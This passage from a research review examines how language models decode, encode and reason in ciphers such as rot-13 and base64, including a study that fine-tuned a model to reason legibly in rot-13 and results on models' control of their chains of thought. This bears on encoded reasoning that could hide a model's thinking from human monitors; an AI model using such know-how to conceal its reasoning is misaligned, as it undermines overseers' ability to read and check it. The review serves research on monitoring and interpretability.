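Familiarity with a cipher must involve more than memorized words, though. GPT-4 did better on improbable strings in rot-13 than in rot-4, and its training data can't have included many of those strings in any cipher. Rot-13 may be common enough for a model to learn its letter conversions thoroughly, while GPT-4o's training examples with a shift of three were mostly ordinary words.

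### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, repeated some of their earlier tests on a preview version. On ordinary sentences, o1 decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13. Its high scores might have hidden a difference, so the researchers tried sentences with unlikely words or scrambled word order. On those, o1 was more accurate with rot-13. Its decoding accuracy also depended strongly on the text, ranging from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

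o1 used far more hidden reasoning tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, even where its accuracy did not differ. A reasoning model can therefore need more tokens for an unfamiliar cipher without becoming less accurate, as long as its output limit is high enough. A tight limit could lower its accuracy on the unfamiliar cipher.

The results for o1 and GPT-4o seem to conflict, because familiarity helped o1 only on unlikely text but helped GPT-4o only on real words. The conflict may come partly from very high and low scores, which can hide a difference between common and rare ciphers. o1 got nearly everything right on ordinary sentences, which left no room for a difference, and GPT-4o got most of the nonsense wrong, which made a difference hard to detect. Comparing common and rare ciphers therefore requires text of intermediate difficulty for the model being tested.

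In one test, some reasoning models did better on the rarer cipher. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, enciphered 262 texts containing details such as names, dates and passport numbers. The models had to work out each cipher's rule from three examples. The scores are percentages of texts decoded exactly.

| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.3 | 0.8 |
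| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 46.2 | 68.3 |
| o1 | 59.9 | 79.0 |

Rot-13 and Atbash both replace each letter with one fixed letter, and both return the original text when applied twice, so confusing the direction does no harm in either. GPT-4o and Gemini could hardly read Atbash, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But o1 and o1-mini scored more than 19 points higher on Atbash than on rot-13. If they had just worked out the rule from the examples, their scores should have been about equal, so something else must have lowered their rot-13 scores. They may have confused rot-13 with other shifts, since it is one of 25 similar ciphers and Atbash has no such variants.

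More recent results suggest that strong models can handle every shift when the text is easy. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on the most probable seven-letter strings from the study by Prabhakar and colleagues, using 25 strings for each of the 25 shifts. A model that could decode only the three common shifts would score at most 12%. With a brief instruction to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2%, GPT-4o 79.5%, and the reasoning model o3-mini between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.

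o3-mini solved 98.4% of the 625 problems, making ten errors. Even if all ten were on the 22 rarer shifts, it would still have decoded more than 98% of those. Any effect of familiarity on its accuracy was therefore tiny, at least for single, fairly common words. This may not hold for long or improbable texts, where the gap reappeared in o1.

For weaker models, part of the gap came from the instructions. Chen and colleagues had models write their own detailed instructions from three sample problems without answers. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 44.2% to 61.4%, and the largest models gained more on the rarer shifts. The researchers suggest that the instructions reminded the models to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. If so, some earlier failures on rare ciphers came from errors in carrying out the procedure, which more practice or a better prompt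 could fix.

All these studies compare ciphers that already differ in frequency, so some other property of the common ciphers could explain the results. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a more direct test of frequency, though not with ciphers. Researchers inserted examples of a special task into training text at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned the task even when it was rare, and the smaller ones did not. This supports the idea that practice causes the gap between common and rare ciphers, and it suggests that the gap should shrink as models grow.

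A model that can read a common cipher may still fail to write in it. DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73% of the rot-13 texts in Li and colleagues' test. But *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes failed attempts to get R1, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen3 models to reason in legible rot-13, even when the question was about the capital of Hawaii and the prompt included the letter conversions. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it.

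## What happens to reasoning when the symbols change but the tokenization is controlled?

Most models still lose accuracy when familiar symbols change but the number of tokens stays the same, so tokenization can't be the only reason disguised text is difficult. The strongest models tested lose very little on short problems. The few experiments that directly test the effect of tokenization used weaker models with low scores, so it's still unclear how much of the loss in more capable models comes from tokenization.

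### Swapping whole tokens

A token-level cipher replaces tokens with other tokens, for example "school" with "apple", so the token count stays the same. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used such ciphers in *ICL CIPHERS* to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

The experiment compared two ways of swapping tokens. In a consistent cipher, each chosen token always turns into the same other token. In one prompt, "to" became "Swift" in every film review, and "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations" became "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody". In an inconsistent cipher, the same tokens change, but each occurrence turns into a token picked at random. Only the consistent cipher has a rule that a model could in principle work out.

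Models tend to do better with common tokens, so swapping common tokens for rare ones would have added another difficulty. To avoid this, Fang and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and swapped tokens only within a group. They swapped tokens that begin with a space only with each other, which kept the gaps between words in place. Wherever possible, they also chose examples that contained the swapped tokens from the test question, so that the model had a chance to learn those substitutions.

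Each prompt in the main test contained 20 solved examples and one new question, with no instructions. In two of the tasks, the model labeled film reviews and Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In HellaSwag, it chose which of four endings best continues a passage, and in WinoGrande, which of two nouns fits a blank. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the inconsistent cipher before the arrow and the consistent cipher after it.

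| Task (share of vocabulary swapped) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

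Models did better with the consistent cipher in 13 of the 16 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, Llama's advantage from the consistent cipher grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 points with fifty. Some of the small differences in the lower rows are weak evidence, because OLMo scored barely above chance with either cipher on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, and WinoGrande, where it is 50%.

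The difference between the two ciphers measures how much a model gains from a code it can learn. It doesn't measure multi-step reasoning, because a review calls for a single judgment and the models answered immediately, without written working. They may not have needed to decode the words. If "love" always becomes "today", "today" will appear often in positive reviews, and a model could learn that connection without working out what "today" stands for. Fang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate learning from recall, and they emphasize the existence of the difference more than its size.

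They also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that turns the internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. Just before a swapped word, the model at first ranked the original word above its substitute. After it had seen the substitute several times, the order reversed. The inconsistent cipher produced no such trend. The model would be expected to show this pattern if it were learning the code, but repeating a word in a prompt also makes that word more likely, even without any decoding.

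Llama's accuracy on Amazon reviews fell smoothly as they swapped a larger share of the vocabulary using the consistent cipher. The text had no more tokens than before, and the new tokens were whole words or word parts of similar frequency. An unfamiliar code can therefore lower accuracy without fragmenting words or adding length.

That loss includes a difficulty that rot-13 wouldn't have even if its words stayed in one piece. A token-level cipher removes the difficulty of fragmented words but adds a conflict between old and new meanings. The rot-13 string "fpubby" ("school") means nothing to a model that can't decode it, but when "Venezuela" replaces "major", the model has to ignore the usual meaning of "Venezuela".

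### Familiar operators with new meanings

Experiments with computer programs suggest that conflicting meanings can do far more harm than extra tokens. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models programs in a small language based on C, along with formal rules defining every symbol. The model had to predict the final value of each variable. Each line can use the results of earlier lines, and loops repeat the process, so the task takes several dependent steps, unlike labelling a review.

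The researchers changed the symbols in two ways. In the swapped version, familiar operators exchange meanings, so + subtracts, − adds and < means "greater than". Under these rules, 7 + 2 is 5. In the rare-symbol version, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords such as "while", and the rules define each character.

With GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer, the median human-written program has 81 tokens in both the usual and the swapped version. Rare symbols raise that to 142, a token inflation of 1.75. The table shows the percentage of these programs for which a model predicted every variable correctly.

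| Model | Usual operators | Swapped meanings | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, immediate answer | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

For most models, swapping the operators' meanings lowered accuracy far more than any other change, although it added no tokens to the programs. QwQ 32B's accuracy fell from 98% to 7% with swapped meanings, but only to 86% with rare symbols that took 75% more tokens. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models rely on the meanings they learned in training, even when the prompt gives them other rules. Chain of thought didn't help with this. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24% to 65% with the usual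 operators, but with swapped meanings the model scored 6% without it and 3% with it.

The comparison is imperfect because rare symbols leave a program's calculation unchanged, while swapped operators change it and may make it easier or harder to follow. But this difference seems unlikely to explain a drop of 91 points.

Most of the models could read the rules. In a preliminary test, they had to match individual rules to English descriptions, and most scored close to 100% with usual, swapped and rare symbols alike. They had trouble applying the rules repeatedly in a program. The format of the rules also affected accuracy. The scores in the table come from rules that break every calculation into tiny steps. With swapped meanings, QwQ's accuracy was 7% under those rules and 71% under rules that describe larger steps. The programs and their tokens were the same both times, so a very low score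 with unfamiliar rules may depend on how the researcher writes the rules.

Rare symbols hardly hindered GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these short programs. Both models did worse on very long, automatically generated programs, which had a median of 9,183 tokens with usual or swapped operators and 19,016 with rare symbols. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 55% with usual operators, 17% with swapped meanings and 23% with rare symbols. Gemini's was 69%, 39% and 47%, respectively. The nearly 10,000 additional tokens could explain part of the drop with rare symbols, but the drop with swapped meanings was larger even though swapping added no tokens.

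### Replacing rare symbols with single tokens

The rare symbols are less familiar than the usual operators and take more tokens, so either property could have lowered the scores. To separate these effects, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the Caucasian Albanian characters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer encodes as one token each, and defined them in the rules the same way as before.

| Rules and prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Usual operators | Rare symbols | Single-token symbols |
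|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny steps, immediate answer | 24 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Tiny steps, chain of thought | 65 | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| Larger steps, immediate answer | 26 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Larger steps, chain of thought | 78 | 18.1 | 16.9 |

Every score fell slightly when the extra tokens were removed, by the equivalent of two to four programs out of 162. If those tokens had been the main obstacle, removing them should have restored much of the lost accuracy. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that inefficient tokenization is not the primary cause of the failures with rare symbols.

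The result is reasonable evidence that extra tokens were not GPT-4o-mini's main problem, even though scores were as low as 7% or 8%. A floor effect mainly hides further drops, and this check was meant to show whether accuracy would rise. With chain of thought, it could have risen by more than 40 points before reaching the level for the usual operators.

The GPT-4o-mini result is much weaker evidence that extra tokens do no harm. A model that can't work with unfamiliar symbols will fail whether each symbol takes one token or three, so its failure can hide any harm from the extra tokens. A model that mostly copes with unfamiliar symbols would be a better candidate for the test. QwQ 32B lost 12 points with rare symbols and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B lost 18. If single-token symbols restored most of those points, fragmentation would be the main cause of the loss in these models, even though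 it wasn't in GPT-4o-mini.

The chain-of-thought scores also vary too much to support a close comparison of rare and single-token symbols. In the main results, GPT-4o-mini scored 27% and 38% with rare symbols under the two kinds of rules. In the single-token check, it scored 21.8% and 18.1% in the same conditions, although the prompts and rules were the same. These gaps of about 5 and 20 points are larger than any difference between rare and single-token symbols. Unstable results from one small model can't settle the question for language models in general.

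### Puzzles in disguised languages

Tokenization is harder to control in a letter substitution than in a change of operators, because substituting letters changes how nearly every word is split into tokens. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied substitutions to 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in a little-known language with their English translations. The contestant must work out the rules of the language and then translate new examples. The researchers disguised the foreign text and left nearly all the English unchanged.

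A careless substitution could make such a problem unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz", "-suz", "-süz" or "-sız", depending on the last vowel before it. Scrambling the vowels at random would destroy the relationship the solver is supposed to discover. Khouja and colleagues therefore handwrote separate substitution rules for each problem to keep related sounds together. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

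The researchers tested 15 model versions on the original problems and up to six disguises of each. The best scores fell from about 0.59 on the originals to 0.48 on the disguised versions, where 1 means every answer matched exactly. This drop could have at least three causes, because the disguise prevents models from using what they already know about a language, makes the text look stranger, and changes its tokens.

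There is good evidence that lost knowledge contributes to the drop in scores. Without the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In some cases it had translated the English directly, for instance into correct Welsh. Memorized answers can't explain the whole drop, because the models also did worse on disguised versions of five 2025 problems that had not yet appeared online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 0.25 on the originals and 0.15 on the disguised versions.

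Khouja and colleagues also found that, among the harder problems, disguise tended to lower scores more in languages with more speakers. Scores fell by 0.59 on a Japanese problem and on a Finnish one, while some disguises of a Navajo problem raised scores. The researchers attribute this pattern to knowledge of the languages, since models have seen much more Finnish than Navajo. But tokenization could produce the same pattern, because a disguise would break up the long tokens of common Finnish words but do less to Navajo words that are already in small pieces. Counting the tokens before and after each disguise might distinguish these explanations.

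### How much the disguise affects people

People don't use a tokenizer, so any drop in their scores must have another cause. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people who spoke only English one problem each from a set of six relatively easy ones. The half who received an original version averaged 21.7%, and the half who received a disguised version averaged 16.0%.

The drop of 5.7 points was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.041) and narrowly missed the usual threshold in another (p = 0.059). It is also hard to interpret because the problems were so difficult that only half the participants did better than chance, which was about 9%. Khouja and colleagues suggest that people found the disguised languages more intimidating and made less effort. The drop may also have occurred because English speakers recognized a few words in the originals, such as "pásta" in Ligurian, a language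 of northern Italy.

The models' average drop on the same six problems was 8.6 points according to the paper's main text and 12.8 according to its appendix. Both figures exceed the human drop of around 6 points, but the reasoning models lost only about as much as people did. If the human figure is right, a drop of that size on easy problems can occur without a tokenizer, though the reasoning models' drop may still have had a different cause.

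In a small test with four models and two problems, the researchers added a description of the steps needed to solve each problem. The average score on the disguised versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76. The puzzles contained the same tokens as before, so the models had some trouble finding the right steps, though the tokens may have caused trouble too.

### Changing the tokens of the puzzles

Khouja and colleagues also tested tokenization directly, on Aya-23-35B, an open model that Cohere designed for 23 languages. They either put a dash between every two characters of the foreign text or passed each character to the model as a separate token. The English part of each problem kept its usual tokens.

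| Problems | Usual tokens | Dashes | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Disguised | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Difference | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Difference as a share of the original score | 43% | 12% | 34% |

The researchers take this as evidence that tokenization alone does not explain the effect of the disguise. Neither unusual presentation raised the score on the disguised problems, and scores were still higher on the originals in all three columns. In their appendix, they describe a "marked drop" after disguise for each type of tokenization, but that is hard to reconcile with the drop of 0.006 for the text with dashes.

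The shrinking difference between the rows could also mean that much of the original problems' advantage depended on familiar tokens. Most of the change comes from the original problems, whose scores fell by 0.036 with dashes and 0.034 with single characters. Scores on the disguised problems, whose words had already lost their usual tokens, fell by only 0.005 and 0.015. What Aya learned about a Turkish word may be tied mainly to the word's usual tokens, and so be less useful when the word is split into letters. Khouja and colleagues also say that the original languages benefit from familiar splits.

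On this reading, knowledge and tokenization are not fully separate explanations, because a model needs recognizable words to use what it knows about a language. But the evidence for this reading is also thin. The disguise lowered the score by 34% of its original value with single characters, not far below the 43% with the usual tokens. Only the dashes nearly removed the difference, and they change the text as well as its tokens.

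All six scores are below 0.09, which leaves little room for a difference to appear and could make comparisons misleading. Single characters lowered the score on 58 of the 81 original problems, but on only 37 of the disguised ones. Part of the reason may be that Aya already scored zero on many disguised problems, so its score couldn't fall.

The experiment also did not test whether better tokens would help with disguised text, because both presentations were unfamiliar to the model. Aya lost 39% of its score on the original problems when they were presented as single characters, about as much as the worst-affected model lost in the English tests of re-split plain text. A disguise that kept familiar tokens would be a fairer test, but such a disguise is hard to design for puzzles that depend on individual sounds.

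The appendix mentions two further complications. Khouja and colleagues limited each response to four times the length of the correct answer, which left Aya almost no room to write out its reasoning. Also, out of 10,765 responses, the number they couldn't process correctly rose from 32 with usual tokens to 289 with dashes and 292 with single characters. If the additional failures were spread evenly, and those responses would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, this lowered the scores by only about 0.002.

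The check therefore shows only that feeding Aya a disguised puzzle in single characters does not make it much better at solving the puzzle. It doesn't show how much of the strongest models' drop from 0.59 to 0.48 comes from tokenization. Those models score high enough for a difference to be visible, but researchers outside the companies that run them usually can't control their tokens directly. They can still change the tokens indirectly by adding dashes or spaces to the text.

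### Number puzzles with spaced words

Another approach is to limit tokenization problems when designing the puzzles. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten olympiad problems about number systems. Languages combine numbers in different ways, usually without naming the operation. English "twenty-three" means 20 + 3, but no part of the word means "plus".

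In the simpler version of the puzzles, single letters stand for the parts of a number, with spaces between them so that each letter should be a separate token. In the other version, the researchers divided each number word into its meaningful parts, gave every part one fixed spelling and put spaces between the parts. Then they replaced each part with a made-up word, formed by joining short tokens from the model's vocabulary. They created new made-up words for every run so the model couldn't recognize the language.

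One of the puzzles comes from Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, which builds 31 as (1 × 20) + 1 + 10. In the disguised puzzle, this becomes "masaad pagig nge masaad opbob = 31". A version with explicit operators has "(masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31". Two other versions replace + and × with Greek letters or with more dummy words, such as "xebrut".

OpenAI's o1-mini solved essentially all the puzzles with familiar operators such as +. Greek letters or dummy words in place of those operators helped much less. In the puzzles made of dummy words, o1-mini did even worse with unfamiliar operators than with none. The spacing and the kind of number word were the same in all these versions, so how the tokenizer splits the number words can't explain why + helped so much more than a Greek letter.

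The plus sign is not only familiar, though. It also reveals part of the solution, whereas a solver who sees a Greek letter has to take the extra step of working out that it means addition. The main finding therefore shows that models had difficulty inferring an unstated operation, but not that they would struggle to do arithmetic in strange symbols once they knew what the symbols meant.

A simpler test in the same study comes closer to changing the symbols alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues made short puzzles about number systems with bases from 4 to 19, excluding base 10. The unknown digits were either the letters A to D or random tokens from the vocabulary. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved the puzzles for all 15 bases with both sets of symbols. GPT-4 failed at bases 12 and 16 with letters but solved all 15 with random tokens. Replacing letters with random tokens apparently didn't reduce these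 models' performance, though the puzzles were easy enough that perfect scores could hide a small effect.

The tokenizer may not split a dummy word back into the two tokens that were joined to make it, since other merges may apply first. The word can therefore have more or fewer tokens than the researchers intended. They also report no comparison with the same puzzles without spaces or dummy words. The controls make tokenization a less likely explanation for the differences between versions, but they don't measure how much ordinary tokenization would have lowered the scores.

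### Programming languages with little training text

Rare programming languages produce a much larger drop. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, invented mostly as jokes or intellectual challenges. GitHub has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as much code in Python as in these languages. Models reached 100% on the same problems in mainstream languages, but no better than 11.2% in the esoteric ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

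The problems require the same algorithms in every language, so the problems alone can't explain the models' failure. But the difference in scores doesn't by itself separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effects of tokenization and length. Brainfuck, one of the five languages, uses only eight punctuation marks. A simple operation can take a long string of them, and a tokenizer may merge several repeated marks into one token. Whitespace, another of the five, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and many tokenizers also merge runs of spaces. When characters are merged, a model has to account for exactly how many each token contains to write a correct program.

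In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two more common languages, most failures were logic errors. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, programs usually failed because they didn't compile, meaning they broke the rules of the language and couldn't run. A program that doesn't compile is poor evidence about reasoning, because the model may have had the right algorithm but failed to write it correctly. This weakens the claim in *EsoLang-Bench* that its results test genuine reasoning.

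Newer coding agents often write a Python program that generates the esoteric code instead of writing that code directly, and their scores can drop sharply when researchers forbid this. An agent that succeeds only with Python can evidently work out the algorithm but struggles to write it in the unfamiliar language.

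## Why might a model read a cipher that it cannot write or think in?

A model reading a cipher is given all the tokens of each word, but a model writing in the cipher has to choose them one at a time and in the right order, often while also working on a problem. A model can therefore translate a cipher accurately and still have trouble producing the right tokens when reasoning in it. Tokenization may not be the only cause, though, because some models also lose accuracy when they have to write ordinary words in a strict format.

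### What a translation test leaves out

People often argue that a model that translates rot-13 accurately can handle the cipher's tokens, so its failure to reason in rot-13 must have another cause. The strength of this argument depends on whether the model translates from rot-13 or into it.

Translating a cipher into English tests only whether a model can read the cipher. The model writes its answer in ordinary tokens, and its knowledge of English helps it fill in letters it failed to decode. For instance, GPT-4 decoded probable words in rot-13 far more often than improbable ones. That knowledge hinders the model when it encodes English, because correct ciphertext looks unlike anything it would normally write. In Musawi and Lu's tests with real words and a shift of six, GPT-4o decoded 80% of the texts and encoded none.

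Translation into the cipher is a better test, since the model has to produce the fragments. If it does this reliably, an inability to spell in the cipher can't explain a failure to reason in it. But the model starts from a finished sentence, which it can consult at every step. Many translation tests also let it write out its working in plain letters, which it can't do when it must reason entirely in the cipher. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts until Prabhakar and colleagues had it decode one letter per line.

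The length of the test matters too. Suppose a model enciphers 86% of 15-word sentences without a mistake. If errors are independent, it will encipher a 150-word solution without a mistake only 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). A misspelled word doesn't always spoil the answer, but a model can score well on single sentences and still have a serious spelling problem.

### Gathering fragments and choosing them

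Suppose a tokenizer splits "frira", the rot-13 form of "seven", into "fr" and "ira". Attention can carry information from the first piece to the second, much as it does in word recovery. The surrounding text also helps. If the sentence is about the number of days in a week, a model that has decoded only three of the five letters may still infer "seven".

To write "seven" as "frira", the model has to go from "seven", which is usually a single token, to the letters inside it. It then has to convert the first letters and find a token that spells them. Both "f" and "fr" would be correct, but "f" has to be followed by "rira" and "fr" by "ira", so the model also has to keep track of which letters it has already written. If it writes "fe" by mistake, no later token can turn the word into "frira".

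In a chain of thought, the model can attend to the problem again at every token, but it has to work out what to write while also spelling it in the cipher.

### Encoding and decoding base64

*Base64Bench* measured reading and writing separately by asking models to decode and encode 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words and web addresses to long runs of random characters. The models answered without written reasoning or tools.

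Most models were better at decoding (reading a code) than encoding (writing in it), and the gap was large for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 8B were better at encoding.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, with 75.9% of its answers exactly right across encoding and decoding. On strings of about 130 random characters, it decoded 58% perfectly and encoded 42% perfectly. With 50 strings of each kind, the difference is eight strings, and part of it could be chance.

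Some of the difference probably comes from length. Base64 turns 130 characters into 176, so the model has more to write when it encodes. If it made errors at the same rate per character in both directions, a success rate of 58% over 130 characters would become 48% over 176, which would account for about 10 of the 16 points. Random strings also remove a usual advantage of decoding, because the decoded text is as unfamiliar to the model as the code, so the gap might be wider for ordinary sentences.

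The scoring penalizes encoding because an encoded answer that a standard decoder can't read scores zero, even if only one character is wrong. This lowers partial-credit scores but doesn't change the number of perfect answers. Many failures were close, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score rose to 91.6% when *Base64Bench* accepted answers at least 95% similar to the right one.

Small models could handle common words but not random strings, which suggests that they had memorized familiar encodings. The larger models' success with random strings suggests that they had partly learned the procedure. But no model encoded any of the longest random strings (about 1,700 characters or more), and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded one.

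### Rot-13 before and after training

The gap is more striking in rot-13. DeepSeek-R1 decoded most of the rot-13 texts in Li and colleagues' test, but it was one of the four open models that could not be prompted to reason in readable rot-13.

Such failures may also occur because models have trouble controlling their reasoning, which has nothing to do with tokens. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that reasoning models follow instructions about their chain of thought less well than instructions about their answers. When told to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time, though avoiding a word requires no unusual tokens. A model that ignores a request for rot-13 and continues in English may have this trouble with control. If it attempts rot-13 but writes gibberish, the problem may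 be spelling. Researchers should count these two failures separately.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* also reports fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model built on one of the four models that had failed, on about 85,500 examples of its own reasoning converted into rot-13. The researchers then asked it 50 questions about US state capitals, each identifying the state only as the place where a famous person was born or died. To answer a question about the first American woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can name the capital.

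The fine-tuned model reasoned in rot-13 and answered 72% of the questions correctly. It often misspelled words, but this didn't seem to affect its accuracy. With small misspellings allowed, the right person appeared in 73.5% of its chains of thought and the right state in 83.7%. Its answers depended more on getting close to the state's name than to the person's name.

The model learned to write rot-13 without a change of tokenizer, so the tokenizer doesn't make writing it impossible. Unfamiliar fragments could still have been the original obstacle, because training gave the model practice with exactly those fragments. Showing that the model needed its ciphered notes would require comparing its 72% score with its score when it has to answer immediately.

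To see how the model produced its ciphered words, the researchers also converted its internal state at each layer into the token it most resembled. In the middle-to-late layers, this was often the English word whose rot-13 form the model was about to complete. The match was best at layer 58 of 80. The model therefore seems to have chosen its words in English and converted them into rot-13 near the end of each pass.

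A second test compared the model's internal state for a name written in English, such as "Sally Ride", with its states during the ciphered reasoning. The states were most similar where the ciphered text mentioned that name, and this effect was strongest around layer 20. So the model also appears to have turned its own rot-13 back into familiar concepts fairly early. Its training examples were direct conversions of English text, so a model trained differently might not work the same way.

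### Random splits and the lowest possible loss

Wolf and colleagues prove two results about training with random tokenization, in which the same text can be split into tokens differently each time. These results also distinguish reading from writing. A model's training loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the text's tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

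The first result is about the text that the model has to predict. Its average loss has three parts:

loss on tokens = loss on the text itself + H + D

H, the entropy of the tokenizer, measures how unpredictable the split is once the text is known. D measures how far the model's probabilities for the different splits are from the true ones. D is never negative, and it is zero if the model has learned those probabilities exactly. H doesn't depend on the model, so training can't remove it.

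Suppose a tokenizer splits each word at random in one of four equally likely ways. Even a model that predicts the next word with certainty can do no better than give each split a probability of 1/4, which adds 2 bits of loss per word. Over 100 words, this raises the lowest loss any model could reach by 200 bits.

The second result applies when only the prompt is split at random. All four splits of a word spell the same word, so they contain the same information about what comes next. The model predicts only the continuation, which keeps its usual split, so it has no random splits to guess. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same as with ordinary tokenization.

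The first result does not show that a cipher must make writing harder and leave reading unaffected, because it depends on randomness, and an ordinary tokenizer splits any given ciphertext in only one way. With one possible split, H is log 1, or zero. Base64 and the Vigenère cipher can spell the same word in several ways, but the word's position determines which, so their entropy is zero too. Because rot-13 is also reversible, a perfect predictor that knew the cipher would have the same total loss on a ciphered text as on the original, spread over more tokens.

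The theorem therefore predicts no permanent penalty for writing in a fixed cipher. It describes the best performance any model could reach but doesn't cover how much training a real model needs to reach it. A model that has rarely written rot-13 might spread its probability over several ways of splitting the same ciphered word into tokens, which would make D positive, but further training could reduce that spread.

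Wolf and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B on prompts and answers that were both split into tokens at random, then measured how often the models' own writing departed from the canonical tokenization. With no random splits in training, 0.01% of the tokens that the model wrote were non-canonical. The share rose to 5.9% when the splits gave the training text 1.24 times its usual number of tokens and to 92% at 2.5 times, but was 42% at 3.3 times, the heaviest setting. When they split only the prompts, the models still wrote more than 99.9% of their tokens canonically, even though the prompts had 3.6 times their usual number of tokens. Training can evidently get a model used to reading unusual splits without teaching it to write them.

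### Edits that change only the tokens

Models sometimes write familiar words in unexpected tokens without any such training. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) gave open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families news articles of 100 to 600 words. They put brackets around 5% of the words in each article, skipping very common ones such as "the". The model had to replace each bracketed word with a different one and leave the rest unchanged.

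They collected more than 11,000 attempted replacements and compared the visible words and the tokens. In some cases the model wrote a new word, and in others it repeated the old word in the same tokens. In the rest, which they call "phantom edits", it spelled the old word with different tokens. For example, a model might replace the single token "unbelievable" with "un", "bel" and "ievable". Phantom edits occurred in all four families and in both small and large models.

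For Gemma 3 4B, Ayoobi and colleagues also counted the tokens in each phantom edit. About 78% had the same number of tokens as the original word, 19.7% had more and 2.3% had fewer. In 72.2% of cases, one token replaced another. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and the researchers identify swaps between these pairs as a main source of phantom edits.

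They interpret phantom edits as failures of reasoning, in which the model treats a change of tokens as a change of word. But the brackets may explain many of them more simply. A word usually has a different token after a bracket than after a space, so a model could produce a phantom edit by copying the word and adding or dropping the brackets, without attempting a replacement. The 19.7% with extra tokens are better evidence of a problem with writing, because the model split a word that it could have written in fewer tokens.

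The researchers then blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to about 0–5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models could find replacements all along. But blocking the tokens that spell the old word makes that word harder to write, which would push a model towards a new one whatever had caused the phantom edits.

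None of these texts were in a cipher, so the rates can't be applied to ciphers. But the results show why the visible text is an incomplete record of what a model wrote. A correctly spelled rot-13 word may be split into different tokens than the tokenizer would normally produce. A person would see no error, but the model would have to continue from those non-canonical tokens. Researchers with access to the tokens can check for this by tokenizing the output again and comparing the two sequences.

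### Competition between spelling and solving

Another hypothesis is that producing constrained text takes up some of the computation that a model would otherwise use on the problem. If the model has to decide on the next step, choose a word and convert it into rot-13 in a single pass through its layers, less of the network may be available for deciding on the step.

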